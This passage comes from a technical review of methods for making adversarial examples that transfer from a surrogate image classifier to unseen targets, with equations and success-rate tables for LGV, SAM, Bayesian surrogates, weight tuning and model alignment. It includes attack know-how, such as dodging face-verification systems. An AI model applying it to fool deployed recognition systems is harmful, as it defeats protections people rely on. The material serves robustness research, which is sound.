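so a smaller ξ lets more of the signal through unchanged. They also replace the network's activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version whose roundness is a second setting. Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, then looks for the pair of values that makes the surrogate's gradients agree best between a simulated image and a noisy copy of it, and with the gradients of the original surrogate. In their version the search follows a round of fine-tuning, but the search itself has only two numbers to choose, whereas fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights.

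## 2022 to 2025: moving through the surrogate's weight space

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 toward the data distribution takes nearly a week and produces one improved set of weights. From 2022, several groups tried using many sets of weights near those of an ordinary trained network. Training the ResNet-50 from different random starting values, or with the photographs in a different order, would have produced different weights and a different input gradient, with about the same accuracy. Part of any one gradient therefore depends on these random choices. An attack that follows that part wastes some of its perturbation budget, because the target model was trained with different random choices.

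Averaging over several networks should cancel these accidents. Suppose network $k$ has the input gradient $s+n_k$, where $s$ is common to all networks trained on the data and $n_k$ is specific to network $k$, perpendicular to $s$ and three times as long. The cosine between this gradient and $s$ is 0.32. If the accidental parts $n_k$ are unrelated, averaging 40 such gradients shrinks the accidental part by a factor of $\sqrt{40}$, and the cosine rises to 0.90. But training 40 ImageNet classifiers from scratch takes a lot of compute, and networks with similar weights may share most of their accidental parts.

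### Noise on the weights

Adding random noise to the first set of weights is the way to get a second set that takes the least computation. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) did this in *LGV* with a ResNet-50, which has 25,557,032 weights. At every step of PGD, they added fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights and computed the input gradient with the noisy weights. Transfer improved against all eight targets, by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points. Adding noise directly to the input gradient did not improve transfer at any strength tested.

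The difference is that noise on the weights reaches the pixels by way of the network. For small noise $e$ on the weights $w_0$,

$$\nabla_x L(w_0+e,x,y)\approx\nabla_x L(w_0,x,y)+J\,e$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of each component of the input gradient with respect to each weight. The noise therefore changes the gradient most in the directions that depend most heavily on the exact weights. Those directions are presumably the accidental ones, and varying them from step to step keeps the attack from relying on them.

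Adding noise to the surrogate's weights helped only within a narrow range of strengths, and too much noise ruins the classifier. The benefit came from changing the noise between attack steps, not from producing a better network. When Gubri and colleagues moved the weights in one random direction and ran the whole attack there, transfer got worse in all ten directions they tried.

### More training at a high learning rate

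LGV, short for Large Geometric Vicinity, replaces the noise with further training:

1. The attacker starts from an ordinary ResNet-50. Its training took 130 epochs, with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell to a tenth every 30 epochs.
2. The attacker trains it for 10 more epochs on ImageNet at a constant learning rate of 0.05.
3. Four times per epoch, the attacker saves a copy of the weights, which gives 40 models.
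4. The attacker shuffles the models and runs PGD, taking the gradient from a different model at each step.

A learning rate of 0.05 is very high for a network that has finished training. The training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first epochs as the weights leave their minimum. The 40 models together classify 70.83% of test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the original network. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 gave reliable improvements. At a rate of 1, training became chaotic, and success against a ResNet-50 target was 9%, compared with 95% at 0.1.

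Gubri and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet images that all the targets classified correctly, with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual one. The ResNet-50 target was a separately trained network. Success rates in per cent:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-V1 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 29.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
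| Ordinary, with momentum and resizing | 81.2 | 63.8 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 33.0 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary, with noise on the weights | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| Average of the 40 sets of weights | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 31.5 | 12.2 |
| LGV, all 40 models | 95.4 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 25.3 |
| LGV, with momentum and resizing | 96.9 | 89.6 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 45.4 |

Momentum and random resizing helped LGV most against the Inception networks, which resemble the surrogate least. Other additions made LGV less effective. For example, SGM, which favours gradients from skip connections, lowered its success rate against the ResNet-50 target from 95.4% to 86.9%. All eight targets in these tests were convolutional networks.

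### Flat regions of the loss

Gubri and colleagues explain LGV's success by picturing the target's loss as roughly a copy of the surrogate's, misaligned by a small shift in the space of images. An adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss then misses the target's peak, while one on a broad peak has a high loss on both models. Suppose the loss at distance $d$ from the top is $10-100d^2$ for a narrow peak and $8-d^2$ for a broad one. On the surrogate, an attack can reach a loss of 10 on the narrow peak and only 8 on the broad one. But if the target's loss is shifted by 0.3, the example at the top of the narrow peak has a loss of 1 on the target, and the one at the top of the broad peak has a loss of 7.91.

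To see whether LGV finds broader peaks, they measured the flatness of the loss in weight space by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, which is smaller when the loss is flatter. (Smoothness is the corresponding measure for the pixels.) It was 558 for the original network, 168 for the individual saved models and 30 for the average of their weights. They also moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions, which raised the ordinary loss by 6.67 for the original network and by 0.40 for the average. Finally, they plotted the losses for images in the plane through an original image and two adversarial examples, one from LGV and one from the original network. The LGV example lay in a broad region of high loss, while the other lay on a sharp peak. The target's loss contours looked like a shifted version of LGV's.

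But flatness cannot be the whole explanation, because each of the 40 models has a flatter loss than the original network and, taken alone, is generally a worse surrogate. Gubri and colleagues report this themselves and conclude that the directions in which the 40 models differ also matter. They tested this in several ways:

- Noise in all directions around the average of the weights gave success rates 16.1 points below LGV's, averaged over the targets.
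- Random mixtures of the 40 models' deviations from their average came within 1.5 points of LGV.
- Deviations collected from a separately trained network, added to this network's average, beat random noise by 8.6 points but fell 7.5 points short of the network's own deviations.

It is surprising that deviations from another network help, since the individual weights of two separately trained networks do not correspond in any obvious way. The deviations may simply reflect which layers tolerate large changes, which would depend on the architecture and very little on the particular network.

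### When a single surrogate transfers best

Ordinary training also passes through many sets of weights, and the last one is usually not the best surrogate. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and crafted adversarial examples on the network after each epoch. Against each of ten targets, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55 and then declined. On ImageNet, transfer also peaked within a few epochs of a learning-rate cut, except against two vision transformers, where the success rate levelled off at a low value.

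*Going Further* presents evidence against an earlier explanation of why stopping early helps. Other researchers had proposed that a network first learns robust features, which small changes to the pixels do not disturb, and later learns fragile ones. The paper tests this with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly fragile features. The explanation implies that a surrogate trained only on fragile features should keep improving as it learns more of them, but its transfer rose and then fell, much like that of a surrogate trained on robust features. A surrogate trained on the original images also worked best at the same epoch against targets trained on either kind of feature.

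The learning rate explains the timing better. When the researchers moved the learning rate cut to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak in transfer moved with it, and with a constant rate there was no peak. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, dropped abruptly after each cut, then slowly rose again as transfer declined. They describe the loss as a valley. At a high rate, the weights bounce between its sides, above the floor. After the cut they descend, and with further training they settle into a deep, narrow hole specific to this network. This also explains why the individual models in LGV are weak, since they come from the bouncing phase. Averaging their weights is another way to move toward the floor.

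If narrow holes are the problem, training should avoid them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, SAM, the method that Zhang and colleagues combined with a gradient penalty, moves the weights $w$ by

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}\right)$$

It first takes a step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. A narrow hole has high walls within distance ρ, so this update drives the weights out of it. For ordinary accuracy, ρ is usually about 0.05. For transfer, the best value was 0.3. Gubri and colleagues compared the resulting surrogates with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with the slightly robust one of Springer and colleagues, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the average success against ten targets, in per cent, and the cost of training relative to the ordinary network:

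| Surrogate | Success on ImageNet | Cost | Success on CIFAR-10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.81 | 1 | 56.06 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97 | 0.77 | 70.16 | 0.36 |
| Slightly robust | 49.74 | 4 | 62.45 | 8 |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 48.75 | 2 | 85.50 | 2 |
| Best SAM variant | 53.14 | 2 | 85.72 | 2 |

Stopping early takes less compute than ordinary training and helps a good deal on CIFAR-10 but adds only two points on ImageNet. SAM adds about 30 points on both. On ImageNet, though, SAM does no better than the slightly robust network, and its best variant leads that network by only 3.4 points. The larger lead on CIFAR-10 is less convincing, because the researchers tuned ρ on that dataset and took the settings for slight adversarial training from Springer and colleagues. But they chose both ρ and the stopping epoch using separate images and target models, so their results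 do not depend on prior access to the targets.

Training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet using SAM with the large ρ lowered accuracy to 67.89%, from 69.84% with ordinary training, so the gain in transfer does not come from a better classifier. Nor does it come from constraining the weights in general, since a stronger penalty on their size made transfer worse.

A more recent method, from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), builds an ensemble from several checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during one training run, instead of looking for the best one. Li, He and colleagues divide what a network learns into knowledge intrinsic to the task, which other architectures share, and knowledge irrelevant to it. The best checkpoints contain mostly task-intrinsic knowledge, and the attacker picks them by a gap in accuracy.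 The researchers report that their ensemble consistently beats traditional ensembles of different architectures on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and remains effective with much less training data. However, beating traditional ensembles is a low bar, because LGV and similar methods also do so easily.

According to both explanations, part of what a network learns is too specific to transfer. *Going Further* detects that part by the sharpness of the loss, while the checkpoint method uses accuracy, which is far easier to measure.

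### A distribution over weights

LGV ends with 40 models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, instead use a probability distribution from which the attacker can draw as many models as they like. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior $p(w\mid D)$ gives the plausibility of each set of weights $w$ in light of the training data $D$. The attack looks for the change δ that is most harmful to plausible models on average:

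$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}L(w_i,x+\delta,y),\qquad w_i\sim p(w\mid D)$$

The attacker draws new models at each step. Nobody can compute the true posterior of a large network, so Li and colleagues begin by approximating it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat w$, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. Without further training, sampling from this Gaussian is the same as adding fresh noise to the trained weights.

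The fine-tuning is new. Its purpose is to make all the draws good classifiers, including the unlucky ones, so it minimises the loss under the worst change $\Delta w$ of the weights up to a certain length λ:

$$\min_{\hat w}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta w\rVert\le\lambda}\ L(\hat w+\Delta w)$$

If the loss is nearly linear over this distance, the worst change points along the gradient, $\Delta w^*=\lambda\nabla L/\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, and it raises the loss by $\lambda\lVert\nabla L\rVert$. The objective is then the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient with respect to the weights. LRS-1 has a similar penalty on the gradient with respect to the pixels.

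Minimising this penalty requires second derivatives, which Li and colleagues estimate from two ordinary gradients. The full update direction is

$$\nabla L(\hat w)+\frac1\gamma\Big(\nabla L(\hat w+\gamma\Delta w^*)-\nabla L(\hat w)\Big)$$

With γ = 1, the two copies of $\nabla L(\hat w)$ cancel, leaving exactly the gradient that SAM uses. Li and colleagues use a smaller γ, but the training method they derive from their Bayesian argument is almost the same as SAM.

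The final version also learns a separate bell curve width for each weight from how much that weight moves during fine-tuning, a technique called SWAG. It uses the same fine-tuning settings as LGV, ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, so the result is close to LGV with a SAM-like penalty and random draws in place of saved copies.

The table gives success rates in per cent at each stage. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18, the perturbation budget was 4/255 and there were six targets. On ImageNet, the surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the budget was 8/255.

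| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, average | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.06 | 39.22 | 35.58 | 15.60 |
| Equal noise, no fine-tuning | 57.36 | 66.70 | 63.50 | 31.04 |
| Equal noise, fine-tuned | 78.98 | 93.48 | 90.00 | 51.02 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 83.38 | 97.74 | 98.06 | 73.24 |

Noise alone helps more here than it did for Gubri and colleagues, perhaps because the perturbation budget on ImageNet is twice as large. On CIFAR-10, noise adds 14.3 points and fine-tuning adds another 21.6. Fine-tuning also improves the draws, as intended. The worst of 100 draws had an accuracy of 90.59% before fine-tuning and 91.91% after.

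The final version averaged a 91.33% success rate over ten convolutional targets on ImageNet, compared with 72.28% for LGV and 27.69% for the ordinary surrogate. On CIFAR-10 it led LGV by only about four points. The results can also be compared with those for LRS. Wu and colleagues evidently ran the same test, since their baseline rates for the ordinary ResNet-50 on VGG19, ResNet-152 and Inception-V3 are identical to the second decimal. On Inception-V3, the Bayesian surrogate's success rate is about 23 points above that of LRS-F. The matching baselines also imply that LRS had half the perturbation budget of the distribution-relevant attack, which probably explains part of the gap between those two methods.

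Attacks succeed much less often against networks that aren't convolutional. Adversarial examples made with the Bayesian surrogate fooled the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B 21.66% and 43.53% of the time, roughly twice LGV's rates of 11.18% and 20.02%. They fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 11.02% of the time, compared with 9.26% for the ordinary surrogate, even though the surrogate and target have the same architecture. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), randomizes the input images as well as the models.

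### Adjusting the weights during the attack

LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning both need training images. Adversarial Weight Tuning, the attack by Chen and colleagues, needs only the image under attack. At each step $t$, with current adversarial example $x'_t$, it does the following:

1. It computes the loss on the adversarial example and the original image together, $L_{AWT}=L(\theta,x'_t,y)+L(\theta,x,y)$.
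2. It moves the weights a little uphill, to $\hat\theta=\theta+\beta\nabla_\theta L_{AWT}$.
3. It computes the gradient at $\hat\theta$ and moves the original weights downhill, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_{\hat\theta}L_{AWT}$.
4. It draws random points near $x'_t$. At each one it takes the input gradient, makes a short step that lowers the loss, takes the gradient again and averages the two.
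5. It averages over all the points, adds momentum and moves the image by the sign of the result, within the perturbation budget.

After the last step, the attacker restores the original weights. Steps 1 to 3 amount to SAM and adversarial training on a single image. They repeatedly train the surrogate to resist the example, so the attack must keep finding changes that still work. BMAT adapts the surrogate in a similar way.

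The theory behind the method is weak. Chen and colleagues treat the target as the surrogate with slightly different weights, and prove that a small enough change in the weights has nearly the same effect as some small change δ in the input. But when the change in the weights is vanishingly small, the output hardly changes, so δ = 0 already satisfies the claim. A separately trained target is much further from the surrogate than that. Chen and colleagues also find a correlation of 0.93 between the lengths of the input gradient and the weight gradient, and use it to justify flattening the loss with respect to the weights. But they measure that correlation across images, so it does not establish that a network whose loss is flatter with respect to its weights also has a flatter loss with respect to the input pixels.

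The experiments are more persuasive. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Chen and colleagues report that Adversarial Weight Tuning improved on the best earlier attacks by an average of nearly 5% against convolutional targets and 10% against transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ViT-B/16 about twice as often as an attack that combines momentum with gradients from nearby points, which succeeded 28.6% of the time. However, step 4 comes from earlier attacks that search for flat regions of the loss without changing the weights. The gains of 5% and 10% therefore better indicate how much the weight tuning adds than the much larger gain over the momentum attack.

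### Memory, training time and attack time

| Method | Extra training | Weights to store | Gradients per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 10 epochs | 40 models | 1 |
| Average of LGV's weights | 10 epochs | 1 model | 1 |
| Bayesian, no fine-tuning | None | 1 model | 1 per model drawn |
| Bayesian, fine-tuned with SWAG | 10 epochs, 2 gradients per batch | A mean and a variance per weight | 1 per model drawn |
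| SAM | Full training at twice the cost | 1 model | 1 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | None | 1 model and a temporary copy | About 44 |

LGV's ten epochs are less than 8% of the original training, and Gubri and colleagues found that five were enough for most targets. Forty ResNet-50s take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, compared with 0.1 for one. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using stored averages. Adding noise to the weights makes these averages inaccurate, so Gubri and colleagues recomputed them for every noisy copy by running 10% of the training images through it. LGV doesn't need this step because training updates the averages.

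Adversarial Weight Tuning needs no preparation, but it takes more computation per image than the LGV attack. With 20 random points, each step takes 40 input gradients, plus four passes through the network for the two weight gradients. Ten steps take about 440 passes, compared with 50 for LGV. But LGV needs extra training, which goes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million images ten times. By this count, LGV takes less computation overall once the attacker has more than about 33,000 images to alter. With fewer images, Adversarial Weight Tuning takes less, and it can also be used without training data.

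### Better weights or more of them?

These methods move the weights to a flatter region, and most of them also attack several models. LGV's results seem to separate the two effects, because averaging its 40 sets of weights gives a single network. Against the ResNet-50 target, replacing the ordinary network with this average added 39.6 points, and attacking all 40 models instead of the average added another 10.5. Against Inception-V1, the gains were 21.1 and 26.6 points. A better single network thus appears to account for most of the gain when the target has the same architecture, while variety among models matters about as much or more when the architecture differs.

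The separation is not clean, though, because averaging weights is itself an approximate way of averaging models. Write $\bar w$ for the average of the $K$ sets of weights and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives introduced above, now taken at $\bar w$. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(w_k,x,y)\approx\nabla_x L(\bar w,x,y)+J\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k-\bar w)$$

Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the last term vanishes and the single network has nearly the same gradient as the whole collection.

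Adversarial examples from Li and colleagues' surrogate transferred better than those from an ensemble of four ordinary networks with different architectures. Across seven convolutional targets, they succeeded 92.21% of the time with the Bayesian ResNet-50, compared with 46.58% for the ensemble and about 27% for the ordinary ResNet-50 alone. The ensemble has more architectural variety, so the Bayesian surrogate's large lead must come mainly from its weights or from its much greater number of models.

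SAM gives the clearest evidence that better weights improve transfer, because it produces a single network and the attack does no averaging. On ten ImageNet targets at 4/255, it raised the success rate from 17.81% to 48.75%. LGV reached 53.5% on the same targets when it started from an ordinary network, and 54.7% when it started from the SAM network. This gain of 1.2 points suggests that the two methods mostly do the same thing, although Gubri and colleagues take it as a sign that they complement each other. LGV's high learning rate may also move the weights out of the region SAM had found. Randomly resizing the images was a more useful addition, raising success from the SAM network to 72.5%.

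## 2022 to 2025: training the surrogate to agree with other models

Moving through weight space requires only the surrogate and, for some methods, its training images. An attacker who also has a second classifier can train the surrogate to match its outputs. Two networks rely on some of the same image features and on some that differ. Training the surrogate to imitate another network should make it rely more on the features they share, and an attack that disturbs those features is more likely to fool a third network.

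This argument has a weak point, because an attack follows the surrogate's input gradient, while imitation usually trains the surrogate to match only other models' outputs on ordinary photographs. Two networks could agree on every training photograph and still respond very differently to small changes in the pixels. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether imitation improves the gradients.

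Papers on this idea call the imitated network the "teacher" or the "witness". This network supervises the surrogate's training, as in the Meta-Transfer Attack, but the surrogate learns from the network's outputs instead of its losses on adversarial examples.

### Soft labels

An ordinary training label gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This leaves out a lot. A photograph of a papillon, a small dog, also looks somewhat like a chihuahua, and there may be a pillow in the picture. The output of a trained classifier spreads its probability over such alternatives, and researchers call it a soft label, or "dark knowledge". Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, trained surrogates from scratch on soft labels alone:

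$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log q_k(\theta,x)\Big]$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the supervising model gives to class $k$, and $q_k(\theta,x)$ is the surrogate's. The formula does not include the correct label. A surrogate trained this way is called a dark surrogate model.

With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training pushes the raw scores of the classes apart without limit. With a soft label of 0.70 for papillon, 0.25 for chihuahua and 0.05 for pillow, the loss is lowest when the surrogate gives exactly those probabilities. The raw score for papillon then exceeds the score for chihuahua by only ln(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03.

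But the supervising model learned from ordinary labels, and it often assigns nearly all the probability to one class for images it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, most of its soft labels are therefore nearly the same as ordinary ones. Yang, Xiao and Yu avoid this by mixing the images first, usually with CutMix. The supervising model then labels the mixed image, whereas standard CutMix mixes the two original labels.

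On CIFAR-10, most of the gain depended on mixing. One-step attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 73.0% of the time. Training the surrogate with soft labels alone raised this to 74.1%, and adding CutMix raised it to 90.7%.

Mixing without soft labels made transfer worse. On ImageNet, Yang, Xiao and Yu trained ResNet-18s with three kinds of mixing and the standard labels, then attacked them with a budget of 16/255 and a combination of momentum, random resizing and other improvements. The success rates in per cent were:

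| Training of the ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 66.4 | 42.8 |
| Cutout, standard labels | 79.5 | 65.8 | 41.9 |
| Mixup, standard labels | 77.8 | 62.6 | 36.6 |
| CutMix, standard labels | 74.0 | 57.4 | 37.1 |
| CutMix, soft labels | 92.4 | 84.0 | 63.0 |

The two CutMix surrogates differ only in their labels, so the labels account for the difference of 18 to 27 points. The harm from standard labels is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing reduce gradient similarity. Label smoothing also spreads probability over the wrong classes, but in the same way for every image of a class. It seems to matter that the soft label describes the particular image.

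Soft labels alone did help on ImageNet, where the supervising model is less certain. An earlier method had trained a surrogate to stand in for an ensemble, using a blend of ordinary labels and soft labels averaged from several supervising models. Yang, Xiao and Yu varied the blend with a single supervising model and found that attacks succeeded most often when the surrogate was trained only on soft labels. Soft labels also helped in face verification. In a dodging attack, which makes a system judge that two photographs of one person show different people, the success rate against the ArcFace model rose from 77.4% to 84.2% with soft labels, and to 90.3% when CutMix was added.

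In most of these experiments, the supervising model had the same architecture as the surrogate, but a different architecture sometimes worked better. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, the success rate against the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 was 63.0% when another DenseNet-121 supplied the soft labels and 80.9% when a ResNet-18 did. All nine targets were convolutional, and most were Inception networks or defences built around them.

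Yang, Xiao and Yu also used a slightly robust ResNet-18 as the supervising model. Targeted success against Inception-v3 was 46.2% with the slightly robust network as the surrogate and 63.1% with a surrogate trained on its soft labels. So a surrogate trained to imitate a slightly robust network can work better than the network itself, though it requires another ordinary training run. They did not run the same targeted test with an ordinary supervising model, so it is unclear how much the supervising model's robustness contributed.

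### Several supervising models of different designs

In *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed that two networks can both classify an image correctly but give quite different probabilities. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred less well between networks whose outputs differed more. They therefore trained a surrogate to agree with four supervising models: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the transformer Swin-T, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

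The surrogate matches two things. For the outputs, the loss adds up its Kullback–Leibler divergence from each supervising model. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical:

$$L_{KD}=\sum_i\sum_k q_k(x)\log\frac{q_k(x)}{p_{i,k}(x)}$$

The other part concerns the input gradients, which addresses the weak point of imitation directly. If two networks had the same input gradient everywhere, PGD would produce the same adversarial example on both. But four supervising models have four gradients, and these can conflict. Suppose two of them are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$. Their sum, (−1, 1), points away from $g_1$. Before adding, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

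$$g_1\leftarrow g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{g_2\cdot g_2}\,g_2$$

This gives (0.2, 0.4), and the same operation turns $g_2$ into (0, 1). The new sum, (0.2, 1.4), points partly in the direction of both original gradients. Training minimises the output loss plus 500 times the squared distance between the surrogate's gradient and this sum.

They trained the surrogates for 600 epochs and attacked them with momentum and random resizing at a budget of 8/255. None of the targets below supervised the training. The figures are plain error rates in per cent:

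| Surrogate | Training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ConvMixer | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 79.77 | 83.10 | 65.68 | 42.73 |
| ResNet-18 | Common knowledge | 93.77 | 94.67 | 89.62 | 73.56 |
| Swin-T | Ordinary | 35.57 | 28.57 | 56.94 | 50.86 |
| Swin-T | Common knowledge | 50.09 | 40.72 | 72.16 | 66.31 |
| ViT-S | Ordinary | 26.80 | 23.26 | 50.20 | – |
| ViT-S | Common knowledge | 66.18 | 58.12 | 78.54 | – |

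Transfer from ResNet-18 to the transformer ViT-S improved by about 31 points. That is more than most earlier methods gained from a convolutional network to a transformer, but the result is on CIFAR-10, which has small images and only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, the average gain was about 10 points for a ResNet-18 and 7 for a Swin-T.

Matching gradients adds little to matching outputs. With momentum alone as the attack, adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled ViT-S 37.17% of the time. Training the surrogate to match only outputs raised this to 59.93%, and matching gradients as well raised it to 62.14%. Matching outputs evidently improves the gradients a good deal even when the training doesn't target them directly. Matching gradients also requires second derivatives, so an attacker with limited compute could reasonably leave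 it out.

### Model alignment

Training a surrogate from scratch on ImageNet takes a lot of compute. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, fine-tune a finished classifier for a single epoch instead. For each training image $x$, the alignment loss is

$$\ell_a(x)=D_{KL}\big(f_{\theta_s}(x),\,f_{\theta_w}(x)\big)$$

where $\theta_s$ are the surrogate's weights, $\theta_w$ are the fixed weights of an independently trained supervising model, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities. The attacker needs no correct labels and no images beyond the original training set. Ma and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, let the learning rate rise briefly and then decay, and tried three learning rates. They stopped after one epoch because a surrogate that copies one supervising model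 too closely starts to learn its peculiarities.

They tested the aligned surrogates with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. For each pair of surrogate and target they chose 1,000 ImageNet images that both classified correctly and on which a direct attack on either one succeeded. The table gives the target's error rate in per cent before alignment, followed by the change in points with each supervising model:

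| Surrogate | Supervising model | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 43.47 | 50.59 | 36.05 | 18.86 | 22.65 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | +24.38 | +27.86 | +19.18 | +1.61 | +9.60 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +6.59 | +8.98 | +4.79 | +0.42 | +2.65 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | +3.61 | +4.41 | +3.60 | +0.14 | +1.36 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | −10.04 | −12.76 | −8.49 | −1.14 | −4.17 |
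| ResNet-50 | Swin | −7.27 | −10.02 | −5.53 | −2.36 | −2.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 21.83 | 21.96 | 21.52 | 51.27 | 21.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-T/16 | +10.71 | +11.30 | +9.89 | +34.69 | +20.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | +4.79 | +2.87 | +4.53 | +21.93 | +6.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | +14.83 | +16.66 | +15.76 | +29.16 | +21.16 |

Smaller supervising models helped more. A ResNet-50 surrogate gained several times as much from the smallest ResNet as from another ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 surrogate gained almost nothing from a ResNet-50 and did worse against most targets with a ResNet-101. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to learn the fine, model-specific features of a larger one and has to rely on features that other models share.

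Soft labels are another possible explanation. A small network fits its training images less closely, so it is less certain about them and its outputs contain more information about the other classes. The paper tests neither explanation directly. Comparing supervising models of the same size but different levels of certainty would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Supervising the surrogate with four separately trained ResNet-18s instead of one increased the gain only slightly, from 19.18 to 21.81 points on Inception-v3 and from 1.61 to 3.78 points on ViT-B/16.

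### What alignment changes in the surrogate

Alignment made the ResNet-50 both smoother and more similar to its supervising ResNet-18. On unaltered images, the average length of the input gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032. Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which fell from 4.16 to 1.25. The cosine similarity between the two networks' input gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096. That is still very low, although the attacker needs the surrogate to be similar to the target, not to the ResNet-18. The smoothing fits earlier results on soft labels, which discourage overconfident outputs and so tend to limit how steeply the outputs change with the pixels.

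Ma and colleagues also plotted the loss around adversarial examples. An example made with the original ResNet-50 lay on a sharp peak that was absent from the target's loss surface, while one made with the aligned network lay in a flatter region. They chose an image for which only the aligned surrogate's attack succeeded, so the plots illustrate the explanation but don't test it. The gradient measurements, averaged over 1,000 images, are better evidence.

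They took all these measurements with small supervising models that improved transfer. It would be revealing to measure the ResNet-50 that they aligned with a vision transformer, because its transfer fell against every target even though the transformer's soft labels should also have smoothed it. If it did become smoother, its gradients must have moved away from those of the targets.

### Aligning regions and adversarial examples

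Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment*, argue that agreement on the final output is too weak a constraint when the two architectures process spatial information differently. Their method keeps the alignment loss and also trains the surrogate to agree with the other model on parts of the image and on adversarial examples.

To compare parts of the image, they use the last layer of features before the network combines them into one prediction. For a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50 has a 7-by-7 grid of features at this point. It normally averages over the 49 positions and classifies the result, but here its final layer classifies each position separately. A transformer classifies each patch in the same way, and pooling brings the two grids to the same size. At every position $q$, the surrogate learns to predict the supervising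 model's most likely class $\hat y_w^{[q]}$:

$$L_{local}(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{q=1}^{HW} CE\big(z_s^{[q]}(x),\,\hat y_w^{[q]}\big)$$

Here $z_s^{[q]}(x)$ is the surrogate's output at position $q$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $CE$ is cross-entropy. The labels are hard labels. Soft labels gave a lower average success rate at this level, 57.8% compared with 63.9% for hard labels.

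For the adversarial part, a few PGD steps find a change to the image that drives the surrogate's output away from the supervising model's output on the original. The surrogate then learns to match the supervising model on the changed image $x'$. The full loss is

$$L_{global}(x)+0.2\,L_{local}(x)+0.02\big[L_{global}(x')+0.02\,L_{local}(x')\big]$$

where $L_{global}$ is the ordinary alignment loss. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for one epoch took about ten hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card, eight of them spent on computing the adversarial examples. Plain alignment took two.

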